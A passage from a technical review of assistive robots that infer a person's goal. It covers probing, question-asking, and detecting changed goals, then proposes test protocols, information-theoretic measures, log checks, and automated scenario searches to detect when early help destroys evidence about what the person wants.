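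*I've Changed My Mind*, from the same laboratory, avoids this by letting the robot discard some of the person's earlier actions. The robot keeps several subsets of those actions, each a hypothesis about which actions still matter, and adds each new action to every subset. If no subset fits any recipe, it infers that the goal has changed. It then removes old actions, starting with those used in the fewest recipes, until the remaining actions and the newest one fit a recipe. In the example, it would drop the salt, keep the oats and conclude that the person wants a parfait. If it forgot every earlier action instead, it would also lose the oats as evidence.

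The robot can't detect a change of goal while the person's actions still fit the old one. If someone switches from oatmeal to parfait, fetching a spoon doesn't reveal the switch, because both meals need one. The robot therefore uses the same strategy as before and takes the steps that serve the most remaining goals, so that the person soon has to do something specific to one goal.

The simulations covered all 870 ordered pairs of different recipes from a list of 30, with the person switching from the first recipe to the second at a random point. These sessions took 28.7 steps on average when the person made no mistakes. The main baseline was a Bayesian filter that allows for goal changes but uses only a short history of actions. When the goal stayed fixed, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through. When it changed, the new method recognized the new goal sooner and wasted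 fewer steps, even when the person made mistakes on 10% of steps. The planner took two to five seconds to choose each action, which is acceptable for fetching ingredients but far too slow for steering an arm.

In the one physical test, the partner was again a researcher, who switched from a berry smoothie to a fruit parfait. The robot detected the change when the researcher put yogurt into a glass instead of the blender. The robot then fetched oats and added fruit. The filter didn't recover until the last step.

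### Earlier probes in shared autonomy

*Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) describes a system that assists people steering a robot. It sometimes moves the robot to states where the user's input will reveal more about the goal, and sometimes towards the goal it has already inferred. Brooks and Szafir compared this system with unassisted control and with conventional goal-oriented assistance, while users were also busy with another task. With both forms of assistance, users completed the task faster than with unassisted control, and the robot's belief about the goal converged faster. Brooks and Szafir report trade-offs between the two forms of assistance rather than an overall winner.

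Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, designed probes for people who can give only very limited input. Their participants used a sip-and-puff device, which is operated by breathing into a tube. Each mode controls only one dimension of motion.

In the earlier example with an upper and a lower target, a push to the right gave the robot no information about which target the user wanted. If the robot switches the device to vertical control, the user has to push up or down. With two equally likely targets and no errors, that input gives one bit of information. If the user or the device gets the direction wrong 10% of the time, the input gives 0.53 bits.

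Gopinath and colleagues score each possible state s, meaning a robot position and a control mode, by

D(s) = I(φ; g | s, history) − λ Σ b(g) × distance(g, s)

Here, I is the mutual information between the person's next measured input φ and the goal g. The last term favours states close to the likely goals. To account for errors, the researchers first measured how reliably each participant produced the intended input.

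One experiment directly compared probing with early commitment. Nine people used the device to move a simulated robot to one of three or four targets, taking turns with the robot. The robot took its turn after about two seconds without input from the person. In one condition, it moved to the most informative nearby state if it was unsure of the goal, and towards its best guess if it was confident. In the other, it always moved towards its best guess.

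With probing, participants finished sooner (p < 0.05), took fewer turns (p < 0.001) and switched modes less often (p < 0.01). They spent a smaller share of the time operating the device (p < 0.001), and the robot gave stronger help towards the correct target (p < 0.01). They succeeded in 93% of trials with probing and 90% without. The p-values may be too small, because the statistical test treats observations as independent even though each person did 48 trials. Participants may also have switched modes less often partly because the robot switched modes for them.

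Under the turn-taking rule, the robot made a short move when a participant stopped, then handed control back. This avoided one of the problems with silence, because the robot couldn't finish the task while the person looked on. A designer could use the same rule in a system without probes.

### Asking

A question is often the simplest probe. Suppose the robot asks "Tea or coffee?" and k is the total penalty for asking, including the delay and the bother of answering. If everyone answers clearly, the average penalty is k. In the empty-mug example, asking is then better than the mug if k is below 2.3. If a share z of people don't answer, the average penalty rises to k + 4z, because the robot has to guess for them.

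Ghose and colleagues note that a robot can't always rely on questions, because the person may be unable to speak or busy talking to someone else. Answers can also be incomplete. "Oatmeal", for example, doesn't specify the toppings or whether to use milk. They suggest using speech to establish the broad goal and actions to reveal the details.

*PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when a household robot should ask questions. The robot can ask about the person's overall intention, the specific help they need, or both, but it can only ask a limited number of questions per day. It stores the answers and the results of its help, so an answer on Monday may make a question on Thursday unnecessary.

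The test used ten simulated people in five virtual homes. A language model generated each person's intentions hour by hour from a personality profile, a routine and a record of earlier behaviour. The robot watched the beginning of an activity and had to work out how to help with the rest. If it asked a question, the simulated person always gave the true answer.

Robots that could ask questions generally identified the needed help better than robots that couldn't. The difference was clearer in the harder set of tasks, where the robot saw a video of the activity without a description. Asking more questions did not always lead to better help. A language model prompted with two examples asked most often and was highly accurate, but two trained systems were also accurate and asked less. One learned by reinforcement learning, and the other learned when to defer to the person.

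To compare them, He and colleagues define *clarification utility* as

U = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

This measure can rank policies in an order that a designer wouldn't want. A kitchen robot that always serves tea without asking is right 60% of the time and scores 0.6. One that always asks is always right but scores 1 / 2 = 0.5. Yet asking is better for any k below 4.0, the average penalty from the first robot's mistakes. The measure weights every question equally, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and leaves out how much harm a wrong action does.

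The rewards for the reinforcement-learning system also discourage questions. The robot earns 1 for correctly acting without asking, and −1 for acting when it should have asked. A necessary question earns 1 − c and an unnecessary one earns −c, where c is the cost of asking. If p is the probability that acting would be correct, the robot earns more on average by asking when

p < (2 − c) / 3

So even if questions carried no penalty, the robot would act without asking once it was more than two thirds sure. In the kitchen, where the penalty for a wrong drink is 10, a question with a penalty of 1 is worthwhile until the robot is 90% sure. A designer who adapts this method should set the rewards to reflect how bad mistakes and questions actually are.

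### Delay, annoyance and influence

Probing can delay the task, but the robot can limit the delay by choosing probes that also advance the task, like fetching the spoon. The simulated cooking results support this, and so do the shorter trials in Gopinath and colleagues' experiment, which is better evidence because it involved people. Even a probe that doesn't advance the task can be worth the delay. In the opening example, putting out the mug could take two steps and still score better than starting on the tea (3.3 compared with 3.68, where lower is better). Probing early is generally better than probing late because the robot can use what it learns for more of the task.

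However, people may not notice the benefit. Gopinath and colleagues' participants rated the probing robot as faster at working out their goal, but the other robot as better at helping them move towards it. Workload scores were almost the same, at 32.75 with probing and 34.45 without. With only nine participants, the study can't rule out a moderate increase in effort or annoyance for some users.

People may also dislike being questioned. The usual response is to have the robot ask only when the answer is likely to change what it does, and remember the answer. He and colleagues' system tries to do this, but their experiment doesn't test whether it makes questions tolerable, because the simulated people never lost patience, misunderstood a question or gave a careless answer to end the conversation. Earlier user studies had checked that such simulated people behave in recognizable and consistent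 ways, but not how real people react to being interrupted. k probably rises when the robot asks repeatedly or at a bad moment. If it rises above 2.3 in the opening example, the robot should use the mug instead of asking.

The most difficult objection is that a probe may change the goal it is meant to reveal, as the moving arm seems to have done for some participants in the candy study. Gopinath and colleagues describe their probes as nudges, which influence a choice without removing options or making any of them harder to choose. A designer can do this by placing the mug equally far from both cupboards, and by asking "Tea or coffee?" instead of "Tea?" Some coffee drinkers might say yes to "Tea?" out of politeness, and a robot that treated every yes as sincere would infer the wrong goal with certainty.

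None of these experiments tested whether neutral probes leave people's goals unchanged. Gopinath and colleagues marked the target in red, so their participants had no preference for the robot to alter. The simulated cooks in the first cooking study kept the same goal throughout, and those in *I've Changed My Mind* switched at random, whatever the robot did. The method in *I've Changed My Mind* can help a robot notice that a person has changed their mind, but not determine whether the robot caused the change.

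## Testing whether an assistant is losing evidence

Suppose a company compares two kitchen robots over 100 mornings. One fetches tea immediately, and people who wanted coffee accept it without comment. The other waits until the person reaches for a drink, then serves that drink.

| Per 100 mornings | Fetches tea immediately | Waits for a reach |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks served and accepted | 100 | 100 |
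| Steps of delay | 0 | 100 |
| Reaches by the person | 0 | 100 |
| Corrections in the log | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong drinks | 40 | 10 |

Evaluations of assistive robots usually report how often the task succeeds, how long it takes, how much input the person gives and how many errors occur. The robot that guesses looks better on those measures. Its fault appears only in the last row, which the company can fill in only if it knows what each person wanted. If the company counts every accepted drink as correct, both robots score 100% for accuracy.

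Low user input is particularly misleading. It means less effort for the user, but the movements they didn't make might have revealed the robot's mistake.

### A test protocol

A designer can check for this by running trials in which the tester knows each person's goal and the robot doesn't:

1. Before the trial, either give the person a card naming the drink to get, or have them write down their own choice in private.
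2. Assign each trial at random to immediate help, later help or no help. With later help, the robot waits one step before it acts.
3. In the trials with immediate help, also choose at random which drink the robot fetches. Otherwise a robot that guesses well makes few wrong offers, and the tester learns little about how people respond to them.
4. Log the person's input, the robot's commands, the resulting motion and the robot's belief as separate records.
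5. In every trial, examine the same period, starting when the robot with immediate help would move. Use only the person's behaviour in that period to predict their goal, and compare the accuracy across the three groups.
6. At the end, offer to exchange the drink for the other one.

If a person's behaviour predicts their goal less accurately when the robot helps immediately than when it doesn't help, the help has removed evidence. Trials in which the robot helps later show whether a short wait would preserve that evidence. People who expect the robot to act may stand still from the beginning, and then waiting one step preserves little evidence.

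The tester should fit a separate predictor for each group and check it on trials left out of the fitting. The robot's own belief is a poor substitute because, if the robot makes the feedback error, it will be most confident in the trials where people did least.

Separate records of the person's and the robot's commands matter because the arm's motion alone can be ambiguous. Suppose a controller adds the two commands together. If the person pushes left at 5 cm per second and the robot pulls right at the same speed, the arm stands still, just as it would if neither did anything. The push is strong evidence of the person's goal but doesn't appear in a log of arm positions.

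In the kitchen, a reach predicts the goal 90% of the time. When the person's silence is uninformative, the tester can only guess tea, which is right 60% of the time. By a standard calculation, 32 trials per group give an 80% chance of detecting this difference. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% with the same chance takes about 200 per group. Both figures assume one trial per person, and repeated trials with the same people usually provide less information.

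### Measuring the loss in bits

Accuracy can miss evidence that changes the robot's belief without changing its best guess. Mutual information, used earlier to define empowerment, counts this evidence too. For a robot action a, the information that the person's response u carries about the goal g is

I(g; u | a) = Σ b(g) P(u | a, g) log₂ [P(u | a, g) / P(u | a)]

with the sum running over every combination of goal and response. The evidence lost by acting is this quantity when the robot waits, minus the same quantity when it acts. The belief b(g) is the one the robot held just before the response, so the measure doesn't credit the response with anything the robot already knew.

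For an unassisted reach, the calculation has four terms:

| Goal | Reach | Probability | Ratio inside the logarithm | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | Tea | 0.54 | 0.9 / 0.58 | 0.342 |
| Tea | Coffee | 0.06 | 0.1 / 0.42 | −0.124 |
| Coffee | Coffee | 0.36 | 0.9 / 0.42 | 0.396 |
| Coffee | Tea | 0.04 | 0.1 / 0.58 | −0.101 |

The total is about 0.51 bits, out of the 0.97 bits of uncertainty the robot started with. If everybody falls silent when the tea arrives, silence has a probability of 1 under both goals. The ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the response carries no information.

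Other responses to the tea give values between and beyond these:

| Response when the robot fetches tea | Information | Change from an unassisted reach |
|---|---|---|
| Everybody is silent | 0 bits | −0.51 |
| 10% of coffee drinkers object, and no tea drinkers | 0.05 bits | −0.46 |
| 60% of coffee drinkers object, and 5% of tea drinkers | 0.28 bits | −0.23 |
| 90% of coffee drinkers object, and no tea drinkers | 0.76 bits | +0.24 |

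In the last case, the robot gets more evidence by acting early than by waiting. If tea drinkers never object, acting early and waiting give equal evidence when about 71% of coffee drinkers object. Starting on the tea becomes the better choice on average at a lower rate, 62.5%, because it saves time, which the measure in bits doesn't include. At 65%, the robot loses about 0.06 bits by starting early, but starting early is still slightly better on average. So the designer needs the measure in bits to find out how much evidence the help destroys, and a calculation of the average outcome, including time, to decide whether to accept the loss.

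Small samples inflate the estimate of information. With two goals, two possible responses and 32 trials, the estimate is too high by about 0.02 bits on average. If the tester sorts behaviour into six categories instead of two, the average error rises to about 0.11 bits, which is more than the real information when 10% of coffee drinkers object. The tester can check for this error by shuffling the goals among the trials many times and recalculating the information each time. Any information that remains on average is an artefact.

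### Learning the goal without changing it

Recording a goal can change the behaviour being tested. Someone who has just written "coffee" may feel bound to it and object to tea when they would normally have accepted it. The test would then underestimate how much evidence is lost. Someone who was assigned a goal may insist on it because they were told to, or readily accept another drink because they don't care which one they get.

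Newman and colleagues designed their candy study around this difficulty, which they call the observer's paradox. Before the choice, they never asked participants which candy they wanted. Asking early might have made people self-conscious about later decisions, and asking after the arm had moved might have led them to invent reasons for what they did. The researchers advertised the study as a "handover game" and showed each person the arm's early motion only once, so it was always new. They also chose a screen-mounted eye tracker over a wearable one, because earlier research had found that wearing a tracker changes where people look.

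This kept the measurement discreet, but left the researchers with only gaze as a guide to the original goal. The gaze predictor ranked the chosen bin first for only 44% of people. If the three candies were equally popular, it supplies about 0.07 of a possible 1.58 bits, removing about 4% of the uncertainty. An unassisted reach in the kitchen removes about half of the robot's uncertainty, so a tester who relies on gaze would need far more people to detect the same effect.

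Randomly assigning people to get help or no help shows how often the robot changes what they end up with. Suppose 40 of 100 people who get no help end up with coffee, but only 4 of 100 do when the robot fetches tea immediately. Random assignment makes the two groups similar, so the robot changed the drink for roughly 36 people. The comparison doesn't identify those people, or show whether they accepted tea while still wanting coffee or came to want tea. Offering an exchange at the end helps, because people who swap their tea for coffee probably still wanted coffee, although those who keep the tea may only be doing so out of politeness.

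A tester can also ask a random half of the participants to record a choice. If both halves object to the robot's help about equally often, the recorded choices are probably safe to use.

### Warning signs in logs

Once a robot is in somebody's home, nobody assigns the goals, but its logs can still suggest that something is wrong.

If the robot's confidence rises while the person gives no input, it may be counting its own motion as evidence. A designer can replay the log through the belief update with the robot's motion unchanged and every human input removed. Any remaining rise in confidence comes from the robot's motion or from how the update interprets a lack of input. A lack of input can be real evidence, so the designer should then check how often the robot was right when it became confident without input.

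A robot may receive few corrections because it guesses well or because its user has given up correcting it. Complaints, unfinished drinks and robot work that the user has undone help to distinguish the two cases. Patel and Chernova sort a simulated user's actions into those the robot made unnecessary, those it left unchanged and those it disrupted by putting an object in the wrong place. They separately count extra actions that undo the robot's work. Both counts are needed, because a robot can disrupt few actions and still create a lot of extra work. With the simulated user that adapted to the robot, the household assistant STREAK disrupted only 10.6% of actions, fewer than any other system except one that knew the future. Yet this was also the test in which STREAK more than doubled the user's work, because the user kept undoing what it did.

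The category of unnecessary actions needs particular care. In the simulation, Patel and Chernova know what the user would have done without the robot. But in a real kitchen, someone who wanted coffee and accepts the robot's tea also skips a trip to the cupboard, and the log records the skipped trip as effort saved.

Another sign is that people end up with the wrong thing more often when help comes sooner. The designer should look at the final result, since an early guess is naturally less accurate than a late one. If 90% of coffee drinkers object to the tea, 96 people in 100 get the right drink when the robot starts immediately. If 10% object, only 64 do, compared with 90 when the robot waits. Ordinary logs can hide this pattern because robots tend to act sooner in easy cases. Making the robot wait on a randomly chosen 1 morning in 20 removes that bias. In one home this gives only about 18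 observations a year, enough to reveal a large problem but not a small one.

Logs are much less useful for predicting how a different policy would perform, because the recorded person can't react to the new policy. When Patel and Chernova tested STREAK, its F1 score fell from 0.677 against fixed records of human behaviour to 0.002 with the adapting user. Another system, SLaTe-PRO, fell from 0.634 to 0.216.

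A designer also should not delete the robot's rejected actions before retraining it. When Patel and Chernova deleted them in a test with a scripted user, the saving in user actions fell by 14.3 percentage points, and the share of disrupted actions rose by 19.1 points. They suggest the cleaned data no longer resembled the situations the robot faced.

### Searching for failures automatically

Laboratory studies cover only a few arrangements of objects. If a failure occurs in 1% of situations, a study with 100 trials has a 37% chance of missing it. *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2020) used a computer search to find such failures. It tested the public code for Javdani and colleagues' hindsight-optimization assistant on a simulated arm with two bottles in front of it. The simulated user wanted one of the bottles,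 and the assistant had to infer which.

The user steered towards the goal through five intermediate points on a straight line. The search could move the bottles, and could shift each point up to 5 cm sideways to represent imprecise steering. Each scenario ended when the hand reached the right bottle or after 10 seconds. The search favoured scenarios that took longer.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis used an algorithm called MAP-Elites to look for the worst scenario of each kind, because looking only for the worst scenario overall would produce something obvious, such as a user who always steers the wrong way. MAP-Elites sorts scenarios into a grid, for example by the distance between the bottles and by how far the user's path departs from a straight line. After 100 random scenarios, it repeatedly picks a stored one, changes it slightly and runs the result. It keeps the new scenario if its cell in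 the grid is empty or if the new scenario took longer than the one already there.

A search of 10,000 scenarios took about 20 minutes with 100 parallel processes. It filled 63% of the grid, compared with 48% for random sampling, which mostly produces average distances and rarely produces extreme ones.

Predictably, the robot went to the wrong bottle when the bottles were close together and the steering was imprecise. But it also failed with a nearly perfect user if one bottle stood behind the other. It stopped at the front bottle on its way to the back one, and stayed there while the user kept steering towards the back.

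Fontaine and Nikolaidis traced this to two causes. The assistant's cost function assigns a lower cost to each step near a target, so its belief shifts towards whichever bottle the hand is near. As the hand approached the front bottle, the robot became almost certain that the user wanted it. When the researchers removed this reduction, the robot reached the right bottle both in this case and in an example with imprecise steering.

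The other cause was that the simulated user pushed more gently as the hand neared the next point on the path, so the robot's pull towards the front bottle could cancel the push. This behaviour was based on pilot tests, in which people pushed hard to correct the robot and then eased off once it took over. A full-strength push freed the arm, so real users could also free it, but only by pushing hard against the robot.

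The researchers suggest starting the reduction in cost at a distance proportional to the gap between the objects. The robot could also avoid actions that would make it nearly certain of one goal, or allow for the possibility that the user changes their mind. The researchers reproduced some of the failures on a real arm with a joystick, which shows that the simulator didn't cause them.

In these scenarios the simulated user never gave up, so the robot kept receiving evidence but misread it. A real user might let go and accept the front bottle. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) describes a general version of the search that can also vary how the simulated person behaves, for example by having the user forget to empty a pot of boiling water before the robot lifts it. A designer could vary the chance that the person stops giving input once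 the robot moves, and look for the smallest chance that leads to the wrong object. Because the simulation sets the user's goal, it can count a wrong bottle as a failure even if the user accepts it.

*Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) records the highest probability that a robot assigns to a wrong goal during a task in which it shares a workspace with a person. To look for lost evidence, a designer could sort test results by this measure and the amount of human input, then examine the cases where the robot became confident in the wrong goal while the person did little.

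Their method trains a neural network to predict how a scenario will turn out and uses the predictions to choose which scenarios to simulate. With the joystick assistant, it found failures when the user was nearly perfect and the objects were far apart, where MAP-Elites had found none. Fontaine and Nikolaidis had concluded from their own search that the robot performed well in such cases. A search that finds no failures is therefore weak evidence that none exist.

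The search also doesn't show how often failures will happen. Bhatt and colleagues recreated four scenarios on a real arm by having a user copy the simulated person's movements. They explain that a study in which people moved freely would need very many participants to observe such rare cases.

### A 2026 benchmark of proactive assistance

In *Proactive Physical AI through Continuous Observation and Timely Intervention*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) test ProAgent, a system that watches a scene and decides for itself when to speak or act. Their evaluation includes 60 cases with a small robot called Reachy Mini, with 20 cases each for guidance during an activity, warnings, and responding to people's needs.

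For each case, the researchers set a reference time at which help becomes appropriate and list the events that should follow. They hide both from the system. The timing score is the average absolute difference between the reference time and the moment the system acts. The outcome score is the share of required events that occur with the right content and the right person or object, or zero if they occur in a forbidden order. ProAgent's average timing error was between 1.3 and 2.0 seconds in the three categories, and its outcome scores were between 0.85 and 0.91. The other systems' best outcome scores were between 0.68 and 0.83.

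These scores help judge whether a system does roughly the expected thing at roughly the expected time, but they can't identify lost evidence. The timing score is the same for an action two seconds early as for one two seconds late, although only the early action could prevent what the person was about to do. Yang and colleagues do distinguish early from late responses in a separate test on recorded video. Of 250 cases, the system responded on time in 143, too early in 71 and too late in 10, and didn't respond in 26, so early responses made up about two thirds of the errors. But the system's response can't change what people in a recording do, so this test can't show what an early response would have prevented.

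The outcome score can reflect a wrong object if the list of required events matches what the person wanted, but it doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the reference time in the kitchen is just after the reach. A robot that fetches tea one step early, preventing everyone from reaching, brings the right drink 60% of the time. So does a robot that waits for the reach but learns nothing from it because its camera is too poor. Both would average 0.6, though the first robot needs to wait and the second needs a better camera. If the required event were "brings a drink", both would score 1.

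Yang and colleagues acknowledge that logs from one policy don't show what would have happened under another. In one of their filmed examples, the robot accompanies a library visitor through a doorway, and they note that nobody has confirmed that the visitor wanted to go there.

A designer could adapt the benchmark by making two versions of each case that begin identically. The person walks to the counter in both, then reaches for the tea in one and the coffee in the other. A system that commits to the same goal in both versions before the reach will be wrong in one, no matter how good its camera is. The designer would also need to report early and late errors separately, let participants respond freely, and repeat each case with the robot holding back. The difference in bits between the runs with and without the robot's help would measure how much evidence that help had removed.
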